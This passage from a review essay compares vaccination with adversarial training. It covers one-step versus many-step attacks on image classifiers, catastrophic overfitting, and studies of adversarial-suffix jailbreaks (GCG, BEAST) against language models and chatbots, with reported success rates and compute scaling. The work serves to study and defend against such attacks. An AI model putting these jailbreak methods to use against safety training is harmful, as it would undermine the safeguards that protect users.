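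Later vaccine makers locked the F protein into its pre-fusion shape. One such vaccine is given to pregnant women so that their antibodies pass to the baby. Szuster-Ciesielska reports that it prevented about 82% of severe RSV illness in the first 90 days of life and 69% over 180 days. This protection is passive, so it does not show that vaccinating infants directly would be equally safe.

Marek's disease, a viral disease of chickens that causes tumours and paralysis, raises the concern that vaccinating a population could help a virus become more virulent. Farmers have vaccinated against it since about 1970, and the virus has become much more virulent over the same decades. The vaccines keep birds from falling ill but are leaky, meaning that vaccinated birds can still catch the virus and pass it on. One hypothesis is that this contributed to the rise in virulence. A strain that kills its host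 within days normally has little time to spread, but it can keep spreading if vaccinated hosts survive.

In *Imperfect Vaccination Can Enhance the Transmission of Highly Virulent Pathogens*, Read, Baigent and colleagues (2015) infected vaccinated and unvaccinated chickens with virus strains of differing virulence. The most virulent strains killed unvaccinated birds so quickly that they shed little virus. Vaccinated birds lived longer, shed far more virus in total and infected other chickens housed with them.

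The experiment shows that a leaky vaccine can keep very virulent strains in circulation. It does not show that vaccination caused those strains to evolve, and Read and colleagues did not claim that it did. Over the same period, poultry farmers kept more birds together and slaughtered many of them younger, which could also have favoured a virus that multiplies quickly. There is no good evidence that human vaccines have made a disease more virulent in this way. Many of them greatly reduce transmission, which leaves virulent strains with fewer chances to spread. Farmers still have good reason to vaccinate against Marek's disease, because the virulent strains kill unvaccinated chickens.

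## Does training on a quickly found attack protect against a thorough search?

Just as a weakened vaccine has to keep the right antigens, a quickly found attack has to expose the same weaknesses as one that takes much longer to find. In some experiments, image classifiers trained on quick attacks became almost as robust as those trained on thorough ones. In others, the classifiers trained on quick attacks ended up with no robustness, and changing a single setting could be enough to cause this failure.

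### One step or many steps

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step attack from Goodfellow and colleagues, measures the slope of the loss only once, at the original image, before it moves every pixel by the full allowance ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the many-step attack that Mądry and colleagues used, begins with a random change δ₀ inside the allowed range and then repeats a smaller step of size α:

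δ_{t+1} = clip[ δ_t + α · sign(∇_x L(f_θ(x + δ_t), y)) ]

The clip function resets any pixel change beyond −ε or ε to that limit. PGD measures the slope again after every step, so it can change direction when the loss starts to fall. An attacker can also run it from several random starts and keep the most damaging result.

A small example shows how one large step can miss the worst point. Suppose an attacker may brighten or darken a single pixel by up to 8 levels on a scale from 0 to 255. Darkening it only lowers the loss, and brightening it by δ levels gives a loss of

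L(δ) = 1 + 0.3δ − 0.05δ²

At δ = 0 the loss is 1 and its slope is 0.3, so FGSM brightens the pixel by all 8 levels. The loss there is only 0.2, so the attack has made the image easier to classify. If PGD starts from the original image and takes steps of one level, the slope falls to 0.2 after one step, 0.1 after two and 0 after three. PGD stops there, at δ = 3, where the loss reaches its maximum of 1.45. A developer who trained on the FGSM version would be using an image the network already handled well, and the weakness at three levels would remain.

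If the loss were linear within the allowed range, FGSM and PGD would find the same worst point. One-step training therefore works only while the network's loss stays fairly linear in that range, and training itself can make it less linear.

### How a random start rescued one-step training

By 2020, many researchers had dismissed FGSM training because the resulting networks failed under PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is Better than Free*, found that it could work with a small change, which was to start each attack at a random point in the allowed range and take the single step from there.

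They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a radius of 8/255 (eight brightness levels). They then attacked each network with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts.

| Training attack | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 minutes |
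| FGSM from a random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| PGD with seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

FGSM from the original image changes almost every pixel by exactly eight levels, up or down, so the network never practises on smaller changes, such as three levels. With a random start, a step of eight or ten levels leaves many pixels between −8 and 8. A step of 16 removes this benefit because it moves every pixel to the limit again, even one that has to go from −8 to 8. When Wong and colleagues ran PGD against a network that had failed, many of the damaging changes lay between zero and the limit. They concluded that training attacks need to cover the whole allowed range.

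The width of the random start also matters. Earlier researchers had used a narrower start with a half-size step. When Wong and colleagues trained networks this way ten times on handwritten digits, accuracy under attack averaged 34.58%, with a standard deviation of 36 percentage points. With a start anywhere in the allowed range and a full step, the average was 86.21% and the standard deviation was less than one point.

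Wong and colleagues also concluded that defenders do not need strong attacks during training and described their method as equally effective as PGD training, but their own table supports a more modest claim. They compared their results partly with the 45.80% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for PGD training, which came from a different network and a weaker test. PGD training beat the best one-step result by 4.6 percentage points when Wong and colleagues gave it the same speed-ups as their own method, though it took more than five times as long.

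FGSM and PGD training gave closer results in the digit experiments. For two small networks, Wong and colleagues could calculate exactly what proportion of test images no allowed attack could cause the network to misclassify, including attacks that nobody has invented. When attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the proportion was 96.8% after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training. Both networks had trained against changes of up to 0.3, but the exact calculation would have taken too long at that limit.

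### A network that disarms its own practice attacks

The networks that scored 0.00% failed only later in training. When Wong and colleagues stopped training early, the one trained on FGSM from the original image still had 38.86% accuracy under PGD. Its robustness grew at first and then disappeared as training continued, a failure they named catastrophic overfitting.

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, distinguish catastrophic overfitting from ordinary overfitting, in which a network does well on its training images and badly on new ones. After a collapse, the network has overfitted to the weak attack, FGSM, and resists it even on new images.

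In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) retrained a network with plain FGSM and saved it every 100 batches. Over one epoch, or pass through the training data, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5%. Most of the fall happened between two consecutive saves, when accuracy under PGD dropped from 44% to 11% while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. A developer watching only clean accuracy and the training loss would have thought training was going well.

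Even a slightly more thorough test could have given false reassurance. After the collapse, the network was still 86% accurate against a three-step version of PGD, but a ten-step version defeated it.

The collapsed network's loss curves in much the same way as in the one-pixel example. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli tried progressively shorter FGSM steps and found that a step about 20% of the full length did the most damage, while the full step did much less. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) calls this pattern "epsilon overfitting". One of the paper's networks resisted a step of six brightness levels but was far more vulnerable to a step of two.

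Once the loss has this shape, FGSM stops finding harmful changes. According to Pan, the network is then effectively training on clean images, so training does not correct the weakness. The RSV vaccine of the 1960s failed in a partly similar way, because it produced plenty of antibodies against the wrong shape of a protein. But manufacturing had changed that protein before anyone received the vaccine, and a patient's immune system cannot change what is in the next dose. In adversarial training, the attack algorithm computes each attack from the current network, so changes to the network during training can make the practice attacks harmless without making the network any safer.

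### Explanations for the collapse

Researchers agree on what a collapsed network looks like but not on what causes the collapse. Wong and colleagues suspected a lack of variety in the training attacks. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli describe another proposal, that large changes cause the collapse and a random start helps by making the average change smaller. In their experiments, plain FGSM training began to collapse at radii above 5/255 and random-start training above 8/255. Shorter steps prevented the collapse but left the network less protected at the full radius, a problem that comes from attack size as well as search effort.

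Li, Jana and colleagues (2020) found in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* that a random start does not always prevent the collapse. When they tested networks every ten batches instead of once an epoch, they saw that robustness had dropped suddenly and recovered within a few batches in a run that had seemed to go well. They think the random start gives the attack a chance to find a useful direction again. This recovery seems to fail eventually, since all 25 of their longer runs collapsed before the 70th epoch.

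In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain the collapse by comparing it to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network give a particular answer. They argue that FGSM's changes contain a pattern for each class, and that the network learns to rely on the pattern instead of the picture. After random-start training at a radius of 16/255, their network had 76.62% accuracy under FGSM and 0.00% under PGD. When they added a term to the training loss that pushed each image's change away from the average change for its class, the network finished with 33.99% accuracy under ten-step PGD.

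This is better evidence than a resemblance, because Zhao and colleagues changed the suspected cause and the collapse did not happen. But many different changes to training also prevent the collapse, including some with no obvious connection to class patterns. The extra term may have worked just by making the attacks more varied.

Pan attributes the collapse to a drift in the network's weights (its parameters) that barely changed the training loss. During training, Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout the collapse. Pan then tested the network at points along a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones. For the copies saved after the collapse, accuracy under PGD fell by 69–77% along this line, while the training loss never varied by more than 7.5%. Training adjusts weights only in response to differences in the loss, so it did almost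 nothing to reverse the drift.

This explanation is better at accounting for why the network fails to recover than for why it drifts, and Pan's mathematical argument is informal. The explanation is compatible with the backdoor one, since reading a class pattern could be one way for the network to keep its training loss low while losing robustness.

### Cures that work on one dataset and fail on another

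Li and colleagues proposed a fix that resembles a booster dose, although it is stronger than the original course, unlike most boosters. They tested the network against PGD every 20 batches, and if its accuracy had dropped by more than ten percentage points, they switched to ten-step PGD training for the next 20 batches. The network regained its robustness each time, even when the rest of its training used plain FGSM.

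Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli instead did not clip attacks to the official limit after a random start, so some training attacks slightly exceeded it. On CIFAR-10 this raised accuracy under PGD from 43.57% to 47.56%, and training remained stable up to a radius of 11/255. Other researchers have added penalties to the training loss. One such penalty, GradAlign, applies when the loss slopes in different directions at neighbouring points, but it requires extra computation.

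SORA adjusts the length of the step to the curvature of the loss. For one pixel with a quadratic loss, the reasoning behind it gives a best step of

α* = α / (1 − g′/g)

where α is the step already tried, g is the slope before it and g′ is the slope after it. In the earlier example, α is 8, g is 0.3 and g′ is −0.5, so the best step is exactly 3. For whole images, Teymourian and colleagues replace α in the numerator with a fixed constant and average the slope ratio over recent batches. They then draw each step at random between zero and the result. Ordinary training already computes almost everything the method needs, so the extra cost is very small.

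On CIFAR-10, SORA chose the longest permitted step for nearly all of training because the loss stayed fairly linear. On PathMNIST, a collection of medical images, it kept changing the step. The rival method N-FGSM, which uses a wider random start and no clipping, does well on CIFAR-10 but ended with 1.90% accuracy under attack on PathMNIST, compared with 35.54% for SORA. Teymourian and colleagues searched for better settings for the older methods and found none that worked well on both kinds of image.

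*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than 20 methods using the same training schedule, the same network for each dataset and no extra data. It measured robustness with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks that needs no tuning. The table gives average accuracy over three runs for some of the methods. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs, and Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes of somewhat larger ones. NuAT penalises a network for giving different outputs on clean and attacked images, and LIET removes label information during training.

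| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Training time on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% | 33 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% | 32 minutes |
| NuAT (one step) | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% | 49 minutes |
| LIET (one step) | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% | 43 minutes |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 117 minutes |

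LIET comes within about half a percentage point of PGD training on all three datasets, in less than half the time. Improvements to one-step training since 2020 have therefore closed most of the gap that Wong and colleagues found. NuAT does equally well on CIFAR-10 but falls far behind on the harder datasets. Some methods are also unreliable between runs. ELLE, for example, averaged 32.46% on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 25 points.

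These scores make one-step training look safer than it is, because Pan and Yao kept the version of each network from the point in training when it did best against ten-step PGD, a stronger attack, on a separate set of images. That is why plain FGSM scores 37.28% instead of something near zero.

Pan's own method uses the same kind of check. If accuracy under ten-step PGD drops by more than eight percentage points from its best level, the method replaces the network's weights with their running average. Two of four runs on CIFAR-10 collapsed without this safeguard, but none did with it. Average accuracy under AutoAttack with the safeguard was 50.45%, almost the same as for PGD training with averaged weights, and training took about half as long.

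The safeguard has to act quickly. In one run, final accuracy was 50.61% with a threshold of eight points but 7.94% with a threshold of ten, which triggered the reset one epoch later. Pan calculates that four successful runs are consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. Another network collapsed on the test images while still scoring well on the images used for the check, so the safeguard would have missed it. Resetting the weights also can't rescue plain FGSM training, because the averaged weights eventually drift too.

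### Short searches for adversarial suffixes

The most direct evidence from language models comes from *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025). The experiments used ten Pythia models with about 8 million to 12 billion parameters, and models from the more capable Qwen2.5 family with 0.5 to 14 billion. Most used classifiers, made by replacing the part of the model that predicts the next token with one that chooses between two labels.

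The classifiers' six tasks were to recognise spam, tell positive film reviews from negative ones, pick the more helpful of two conversations with an assistant, pick the more harmless of two such conversations, check whether two passwords match, and say which of two words is longer. The attack success rate was the share of correctly classified examples that an attack turned into errors.

All the attacks added tokens to the end of the text:

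- RandomToken tries ten random tokens at a time until something works or its budget runs out.
- Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) also uses ten tokens, but in each round it uses the model's gradients to pick out promising replacements and keeps the best one it tests.
- BEAST builds a suffix of 25 tokens one at a time, keeping several candidates as it goes.

Before adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

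In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 attacked examples to a growing pool and trained the model on 1,000 examples. From the fourth round on, they drew 800 of these from the pool, favoring recent examples and those that were difficult for the model. The rest were clean.

They also lengthened the GCG search from 8 iterations to 64 during training, because an attack of fixed strength almost stopped succeeding as the model improved. The smallest models trained for 60 rounds and the largest for five, to keep total computation similar. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further training brought it below 5%. Accuracy on clean text generally held steady or improved.

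Howe and colleagues then doubled the search to 128 iterations, and training on the shorter search still protected models of every size. The models also showed no sudden collapse like the one in image classifiers. One likely reason is that even the weakest GCG attack in training measured the gradients eight times, so it was more like a short run of PGD than like FGSM. But doubling the search is a small increase, and an attacker could easily search for much longer.

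Training on random tokens gave much less protection against GCG. The attack success rate fell from above 95% to below 75% on small models, and by less on large ones. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models learned something simple, such as ignoring strange words at the end of the input, while large models already had that much robustness and needed training on better attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues had similarly found that training image models on random noise barely helped against changes aimed at the network's weaknesses. A search that takes little compute can still produce useful training examples if it follows the gradient, but thousands of random guesses may not help much.

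In the opposite direction, training on GCG gave strong protection against BEAST, which is the weaker of the two attacks in these experiments.

All of this training used suffixes, so Howe and colleagues also tested the models, without retraining them, on attacks that placed the GCG tokens elsewhere in the text. When the tokens came 90% of the way through, large Pythia models kept most of their protection on the spam task, while small models improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model was reliably protected when the tokens came at the beginning, though this test took a lot of computation and was run only once. The models may have learned partly to give less weight to the end of a text, which would help only against attackers who put their tokens there.

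### Who gains when both sides spend more?

Howe and colleagues found that attacks improved smoothly with computation. For models without adversarial training, they modelled the attack success rate ρ as a function of the computation κ spent on the attack:

ρ / (1 − ρ) = 10^b · κ^a

The constants a and b depend on the model, the task and the attack. Doubling the computation multiplies the odds of success by 2^a. If a is positive, the success rate rises towards 100% as κ grows, so attacking a more robust model takes more computation but is still possible. Adversarial training increased the computation attacks needed, but success still rose smoothly as attackers used more.

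Howe and colleagues calculated how much computation GCG needed for a 2% success rate on a single input, and how this changed as the defender did more adversarial training. On a graph of the attacker's computation against the defender's, with logarithmic scales, the slope was below 1 for every model size. If the slope were 0.5, for example, doubling the defender's computation would multiply the computation the attacker needs by only 2^0.5, or about 1.4. An attacker who also doubled their computation would then have more than they needed for a 2% success rate.

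Larger models narrowed the attacker's advantage. They needed fewer rounds of training to reach a given level of robustness, though each round took more compute, and attacking them also took more compute. Howe and colleagues suggest that with large enough models, attacking could eventually take more compute than defending. They are extrapolating from the sizes they tested, and the trend was worse for the defender when the attacker switched to a different attack or moved the tokens.

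The slope shows which side gains as compute budgets grow, but it doesn't show which side uses more compute. A developer does adversarial training once for all users, while an attacker uses compute on every search. But the attacker needs only one success, so a 2% success rate may be enough for someone who can try many harmful requests.

### From small classifiers to current language models

Classifiers make this kind of measurement much easier. A label is either right or wrong, whereas Howe and colleagues needed another language model to judge whether a chatbot had answered a harmful question. Even very small models could do most of the classification tasks, so they could compare models more than a thousand times apart in size. The results also apply fairly directly to the classifiers that companies use to filter harmful text.

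These results apply less directly to a chatbot. An attack fools one of these classifiers if it switches the answer from one label to the other, but a successful jailbreak has to produce a whole answer that is useful to the attacker. The model can fail to give one in many ways, such as by refusing, misunderstanding or giving poor information. Developers may also surround a chatbot with filters and other defences that these experiments did not include.

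Howe and colleagues tested chat versions of Qwen2.5 on harmful requests, and the larger ones resisted GCG better. The researchers attribute this to the safety training the models had already received. But they did not adversarially train these models, so the experiment cannot show whether training against short searches protects a chatbot against long ones.

The largest model adversarially trained in these experiments had about 12 billion parameters, and the attacks were standard ones with short suffixes. Later experiments have tested longer suffixes and attackers who adapt to a particular defence. The main uncertainty about search effort is how far the protection extends beyond a doubling. An attacker might search a thousand times longer than the developer did, and the smooth curves imply this would succeed more often. How much more often depends on the slope, which varied between tasks,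 attacks and model families even among these small classifiers.

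## Does training on small or short attacks protect against larger or longer ones?

An attacker who gains little from searching longer can still use a larger attack, such as a wider radius for an image or a longer suffix for a prompt. In the typhoid experiments, killed vaccines protected volunteers against one dose but failed against a dose a hundred times larger. Image classifiers usually lose most of their protection at about twice the attack size they trained on. In experiments so far, language models have held up better against suffixes longer than those they trained on.

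### Image classifiers beyond their training radius

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020) attacked a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs with perturbations of up to 8/255. Its accuracy against 200-step PGD was 53% at that size, 18% at 16/255 and 1% at 32/255, while random guessing among the ten classes would get 10%. The drop was steeper on handwritten digits. A network trained with perturbations of up to 0.3, on pixel values from 0 to 1, had 91% accuracy at 0.3 and only 15% at 0.4.

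The training loss counts only changes inside the allowed set Δ, so training does nothing to correct a weakness just outside it. Shaeiri and colleagues therefore warn against expecting a network to resist larger attacks than those it was trained on. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) compares several training methods and notes that all tend to have similarly low robustness once the attack exceeds the training radius.

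When accuracy under attack is measured, a single harmful change is enough to count an image as lost. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) also measures how rare harmful changes are. They were rarer in a network trained at one radius than in an ordinary network, even at much larger radii where both networks' accuracy under attack was close to zero. Training on small attacks may therefore still slow down an attacker who can search only briefly. Harmful changes were also slightly rarer at exactly the training radius than just below it, possibly because training removed some at the edge of the allowed range and left others inside it, much like epsilon overfitting in one-step training.

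Protection declined more slowly in an experiment with a weaker kind of attack, the universal perturbation, which is a single pattern that the attacker adds to every image. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) describes a network trained against such patterns at 10/255. Its accuracy under attack was 61.7% at that size and 36.4% at 15/255, where the unprotected network's accuracy was 2.7%. Because the attacker can't fit the pattern to each image, these results are little evidence of how the network would do against PGD at 15/255.

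Tests with small attacks can also hide differences between defences. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) replaces the training attacks with a penalty on the network that takes less computation. On handwritten digits, the penalty worked as well as PGD training when the change was at most 2% of the image, measured by overall distance, but worse beyond that. It also did worse when the attacker could change every pixel by 0.01 or more. A digit image has 784 pixels, and changing all of them by ε moves the image by an overall distance of √784 · ε, or 28ε, so a limit of 0.01 per pixel allows an overall distance of 0.28.

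Developers could train on attacks of the largest size they expect to face. This helps, but on photographs most attacks of that size still succeed, and accuracy on clean images falls. When Teymourian and colleagues raised the attack size in SORA's training from 4/255 to 16/255, accuracy on clean images fell from 87.85% to 67.66%. Accuracy under ten-step PGD, evidently at the same size as in training, fell from 66.86% to 27.12%. That 27.12% is better than the 18% that Shaeiri and colleagues measured at 16/255 for a network trained at half that size, although the networks and attacks differed.

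Training on attacks slightly larger than those used in testing helps only a little. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) tried training radii 10% and 20% larger than the test radius of 8/255. Accuracy under attack was 51.65% and 51.81%, respectively, and the paper calls the benefit of tuning the radius marginal.

### Small attacks as preparation for large ones

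Training on small attacks can also prepare a network to learn from larger ones. Shaeiri and colleagues found that networks that classify digits learned almost nothing when trained from scratch on attacks with a radius above about 0.35. Changing the network's design, the learning rate or the attack's settings made little difference. But a network already trained at 0.3 reached 90% accuracy against attacks at 0.4 after five more epochs of training at that radius, and its accuracy on clean digits stayed at 98%.

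A suitable network could still recognise the digits at 0.4, so the task itself did not limit accuracy to 15%. Accuracy was that low because training at 0.3 had not taught the network to recognise digits under larger changes. On photographs, the same method was less effective and had greater drawbacks.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean images | Attack of 8/255 | Attack of 16/255 | Attack of 32/255 |
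|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 only | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

Starting from a network trained only on clean images did not help, so the small attacks must have contributed something that ordinary training did not. Shaeiri and colleagues plotted the loss along a straight line between a network's parameters before and after training. When training against attacks with a large radius started from random parameters, the loss rose and fell along the line, which makes it hard for training to get from one end to the other. When it started from a network that already resisted smaller attacks, the loss curved much more like a simple bowl.

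The digit networks also appeared to learn at radii of 0.5 or more, where no classifier should succeed because an attacker can turn every picture the same grey. The training attack must have missed the worst changes at those sizes. It may have missed some at smaller sizes too, although the researchers used a more thorough attack for their final tests.

### Curriculum and friendly adversarial training

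Two older methods also start with milder examples. They reduce the search effort and keep the radius the same, although both are usually described as training on weaker attacks.

In *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, Cai, Du and colleagues (2018) began training on clean images, then added one PGD step to the attack each time the network went ten epochs without improving. Under their full set of attacks on CIFAR-10, the basic form of the method reached 41.09% accuracy, slightly below the 45.39% for ordinary PGD training.

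Training on longer attacks could make a network lose its resistance to shorter ones, a problem called forgetting. On a collection of house-number photographs, one network's accuracy against six-step PGD reached almost 100%, then fell below 10% as training moved on to longer attacks. Cai and colleagues responded by mixing attacks of every earlier length into each batch. On CIFAR-10, the network trained this way had 73.36% accuracy against PGD with up to seven steps, the most used in its training. Its accuracy was 2.85% under the full set of attacks, which included PGD with up to 100 steps.

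To fix this, Cai and colleagues rounded every pixel to one of 16 brightness levels before feeding the image to the network. An attack of 8/255 can then move a pixel by at most one level, so the attacker has far fewer distinct images to try. With rounding, accuracy rose to 65.93%. But rounding also hides the slope of the loss from a gradient attack, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers had easily broken it when defenders used it alone. The improvement may therefore come partly from attacks that search badly through the rounding step.

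Friendly adversarial training does better in this respect. In *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) stop PGD soon after it first fools the network, usually within three further steps. Ordinary PGD keeps going, and may push a picture of a cat so far that the network's internal representation of it resembles that of a dog, while the label is still "cat". Zhang and colleagues argue that the network cannot learn a sensible boundary from such examples. As the network improves, PGD needs more steps to fool it, so the training attacks get stronger without a fixed schedule.

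The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with attacks at the full 8/255. They took the figures for the first three methods from an earlier comparison. Dynamic training, proposed in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, controls how close each attack comes to the worst point it can reach.

| Training method | Clean images | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD training | 87.30% | 45.80% |
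| Curriculum | 77.43% | 46.06% |
| Dynamic | 85.03% | 48.70% |
| Friendly, radius 8/255 | 89.34% | 46.13% |
| Friendly, radius 16/255 | 87.00% | 49.86% |

Friendly training stayed robust against full-size attacks and was slightly more accurate on clean images than ordinary PGD training. It also allowed larger training radii. Ordinary training broke down above about 15/255, while networks with friendly training continued to improve against attacks of 16/255. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), a survey, credits both curriculum and friendly training with improving accuracy on clean images while preserving robustness. The table supports this claim for friendly training but not for the curriculum method, which lost about ten percentage points of accuracy on clean images.

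Zhang and colleagues did not test with AutoAttack, and their figures of around 50% are no longer impressive. Their work still shows that a network can learn from attacks that stop early, provided the attacks cover the whole radius. This gives no reason to think a smaller radius would be enough.

### A theory of short suffixes

Fu and colleagues are more hopeful about language models. They argue that a developer can defend against a suffix of M tokens by training on suffixes whose length grows only as the square root of M. Their mathematical argument concerns a transformer (the type of network behind language models) with one layer and no nonlinear steps, which is much simpler than a chatbot.

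Its prompt is a list of N solved examples followed by a question. Each example consists of d numbers, x, and an answer, y = w · x. The hidden weights w are the same throughout a prompt but differ between prompts, so the model has to infer the rule from the examples. The attacker adds M more solved examples just before the question, then shifts each x by a distance of up to ε without updating its answer, so that these examples suggest the wrong rule. The M examples represent the adversarial suffix, and the limit ε represents a real attacker's having to choose each token from a fixed vocabulary.

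The model's error under attack is

R(θ, M) = E[ max ½(ŷ − y)² ]

where ŷ is its answer to the question, y is the correct answer, and the maximum covers every allowed set of shifts. Adversarial training looks for the parameters θ that make this as small as possible for a suffix of M_train examples.

The maximum is too tangled to solve exactly, because the shifts appear several times in the model's calculation. Fu and colleagues replace the error with a surrogate loss, a simpler quantity that is never smaller than the true one. It has four parts. Two of them start at zero and stay there throughout training, given the starting parameters that the proof assumes. The remaining two are

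2 · E[(ŷ₀ − y)²] + 2ε² · ψ(M_train) · v² · E[‖Kx‖²]

with ψ(M) = M² · tr(Λ) / (N + M)². Here ŷ₀ is the model's answer when the attacker has shifted nothing, v and K are the parameters that still matter, x is the question, and tr(Λ) is the total variance of the d numbers in an example. The first part rewards correct answers. The second penalises large parameters, since a model that reacts strongly to its examples also reacts strongly to false ones. A longer training suffix increases the penalty.

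Training therefore makes the model's answers smaller, even when nobody attacks it. In the simplest case, with one number per example, a variance of 1, 80 ordinary examples and ε = 5, the model's answer without an attack is on average about half the correct value after training on a suffix of 20 examples, and about a quarter after training on a suffix of 40.

For a model trained this way and attacked with a suffix of M_test examples, Fu and colleagues prove that

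R ≤ O(d) + O(d²/N) + O(N² · M_test² / M_train⁴)

The O notation means "at most some constant times this quantity". Only the last term depends on the suffix lengths. Once the penalty dominates, the parameters shrink roughly as 1/M_train². The attack's damage grows with the squares of M_test and the parameters, which gives M_test²/M_train⁴.

This fraction is the fourth power of √M_test / M_train, so the bound stays the same as long as that ratio does. Doubling the training length therefore offsets a fourfold increase in attack length. For example, the ratio is about 0.55 when a model trains on 10 tokens and faces 30 (√30/10), and also when it trains on 20 and faces 120 (√120/20).

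### What the bound leaves open

An upper bound limits how bad the error can be, but the true error may be much lower and may depend on the suffix lengths differently. Also, the theorem applies to a model that minimises the surrogate loss, which may not be the model with the lowest error under attack.

This bound is loose. A model that always answered zero would have an error of ½ · tr(Λ) whatever the attacker did. According to the proof, the bound is never below 2 · tr(Λ), four times as much, so it cannot show that the trained model does better than one that always answers zero.

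The theorem also leaves out constants, so it does not imply that training on 11-token attacks is enough to resist 120-token attacks, even though the square root of 120 is about 11. It describes how the two lengths grow together, and experiments are needed to measure how much protection a given ratio provides.

Finally, the theoretical result applies to a one-layer model that estimates a linear rule, which is very different from a chatbot. The attacker in the theory wants to cause any large error, while someone using a jailbreak wants a particular harmful answer. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this difference but argue that the two problems are similar enough for the theory to be a useful guide.

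### Twenty tokens against 120

Fu and colleagues tested the idea on five chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Vicuna, Mistral, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. They trained a separate version of each model on GCG suffixes of 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 tokens. They then attacked every version with suffixes of eight lengths between 5 and 120 tokens, which gave 48 combinations of training and attack length for each model and attack method.

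Training lasted 125 rounds and adjusted only a small set of added parameters. Each round used 8 attacked harmful requests, each paired with one of four stock refusals, and 56 ordinary requests. The test used 100 harmful requests. The model answered each attacked request ten times, and the test was fairly strict, counting the attack as a success if another language model judged any of the ten answers harmful.

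After training on 20 tokens, attack success was at least 30% lower in every setting, including attacks with 120 tokens. Fu and colleagues do not specify whether they mean percentage points or a relative reduction. The difference could be large for a model that was already hard to attack, since a relative cut of 30% from a success rate of 40% would leave 28%, while a cut of 30 points would leave 10%. In the cases where they give exact figures, the protection was much better than this minimum. These are the success rates of GCG against a larger model, Vicuna with 13 billion parameters:

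| Training suffix | 5-token attack | 20-token attack | 40-token attack | 80-token attack | 120-token attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 99% | 96% | 96% | 98% |
| 5 tokens | 11% | 30% | 53% | 67% | 68% |
| 20 tokens | 12% | 11% | 6% | 6% | 7% |

The row for five-token training resembles the image results. Protection was good at the training length and weakened as the attack grew, although even at 120 tokens the model did better than with no training. A simple check also supports the square-root rule. Training on 5 tokens and facing 5 gives the same ratio, about 0.45, as training on 20 and facing 80. The attack succeeded 11% of the time in the first case and 6% in the second, a difference that could be chance with 100 requests per test.

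But the rule does not fit the row for 20-token training, where the success rate fell slightly as the attack grew from 5 to 120 tokens, even though the ratio rose almost fivefold. After 20-token training, success rates were also roughly flat for Mistral (6–11%) and Llama 3 (1–8%). The ratio seems to describe how undertrained models fail, and to matter much less once the training suffixes reach about 20 tokens.

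Models may learn something about suffixes that applies at any length, or the longer attacks may not have been at full strength. Fu and colleagues gave GCG 500 search steps at every length, although each extra token multiplies the number of possible suffixes. That may be too few steps for a 120-token attack to make much use of its extra length. Kim and colleagues needed a longer search to break their defended "purple" model.

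The training attacks were shorter as well as smaller, with only 150 steps. The models therefore withstood a search more than three times as long as in training, somewhat beyond the doubling that Howe and colleagues tested on classifiers.

### Other attacks that add a suffix

Across the 48 combinations, the ratio correlated strongly with GCG's success rate on all five models, with coefficients above 0.7 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). These correlations are less certain than they would be with 48 independent points, because the points for each model come from only six training runs. A run that happened to go well or badly would affect eight points at once.

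Results were uneven for attacks the models had not trained on. With BEAST, the coefficient was 0.58 for Qwen2.5 but only 0.26 for Llama 3, too low to rule out chance. With GCQ, which searches by repeatedly querying models, it was about 0.7 for three models and zero for Llama 3. Even where the relationship was weak, training kept the attacks' success rate at or below 50%. Two other attacks, AmpleGCG and AutoDAN, almost never worked after training, so there was little variation for the ratio to explain.

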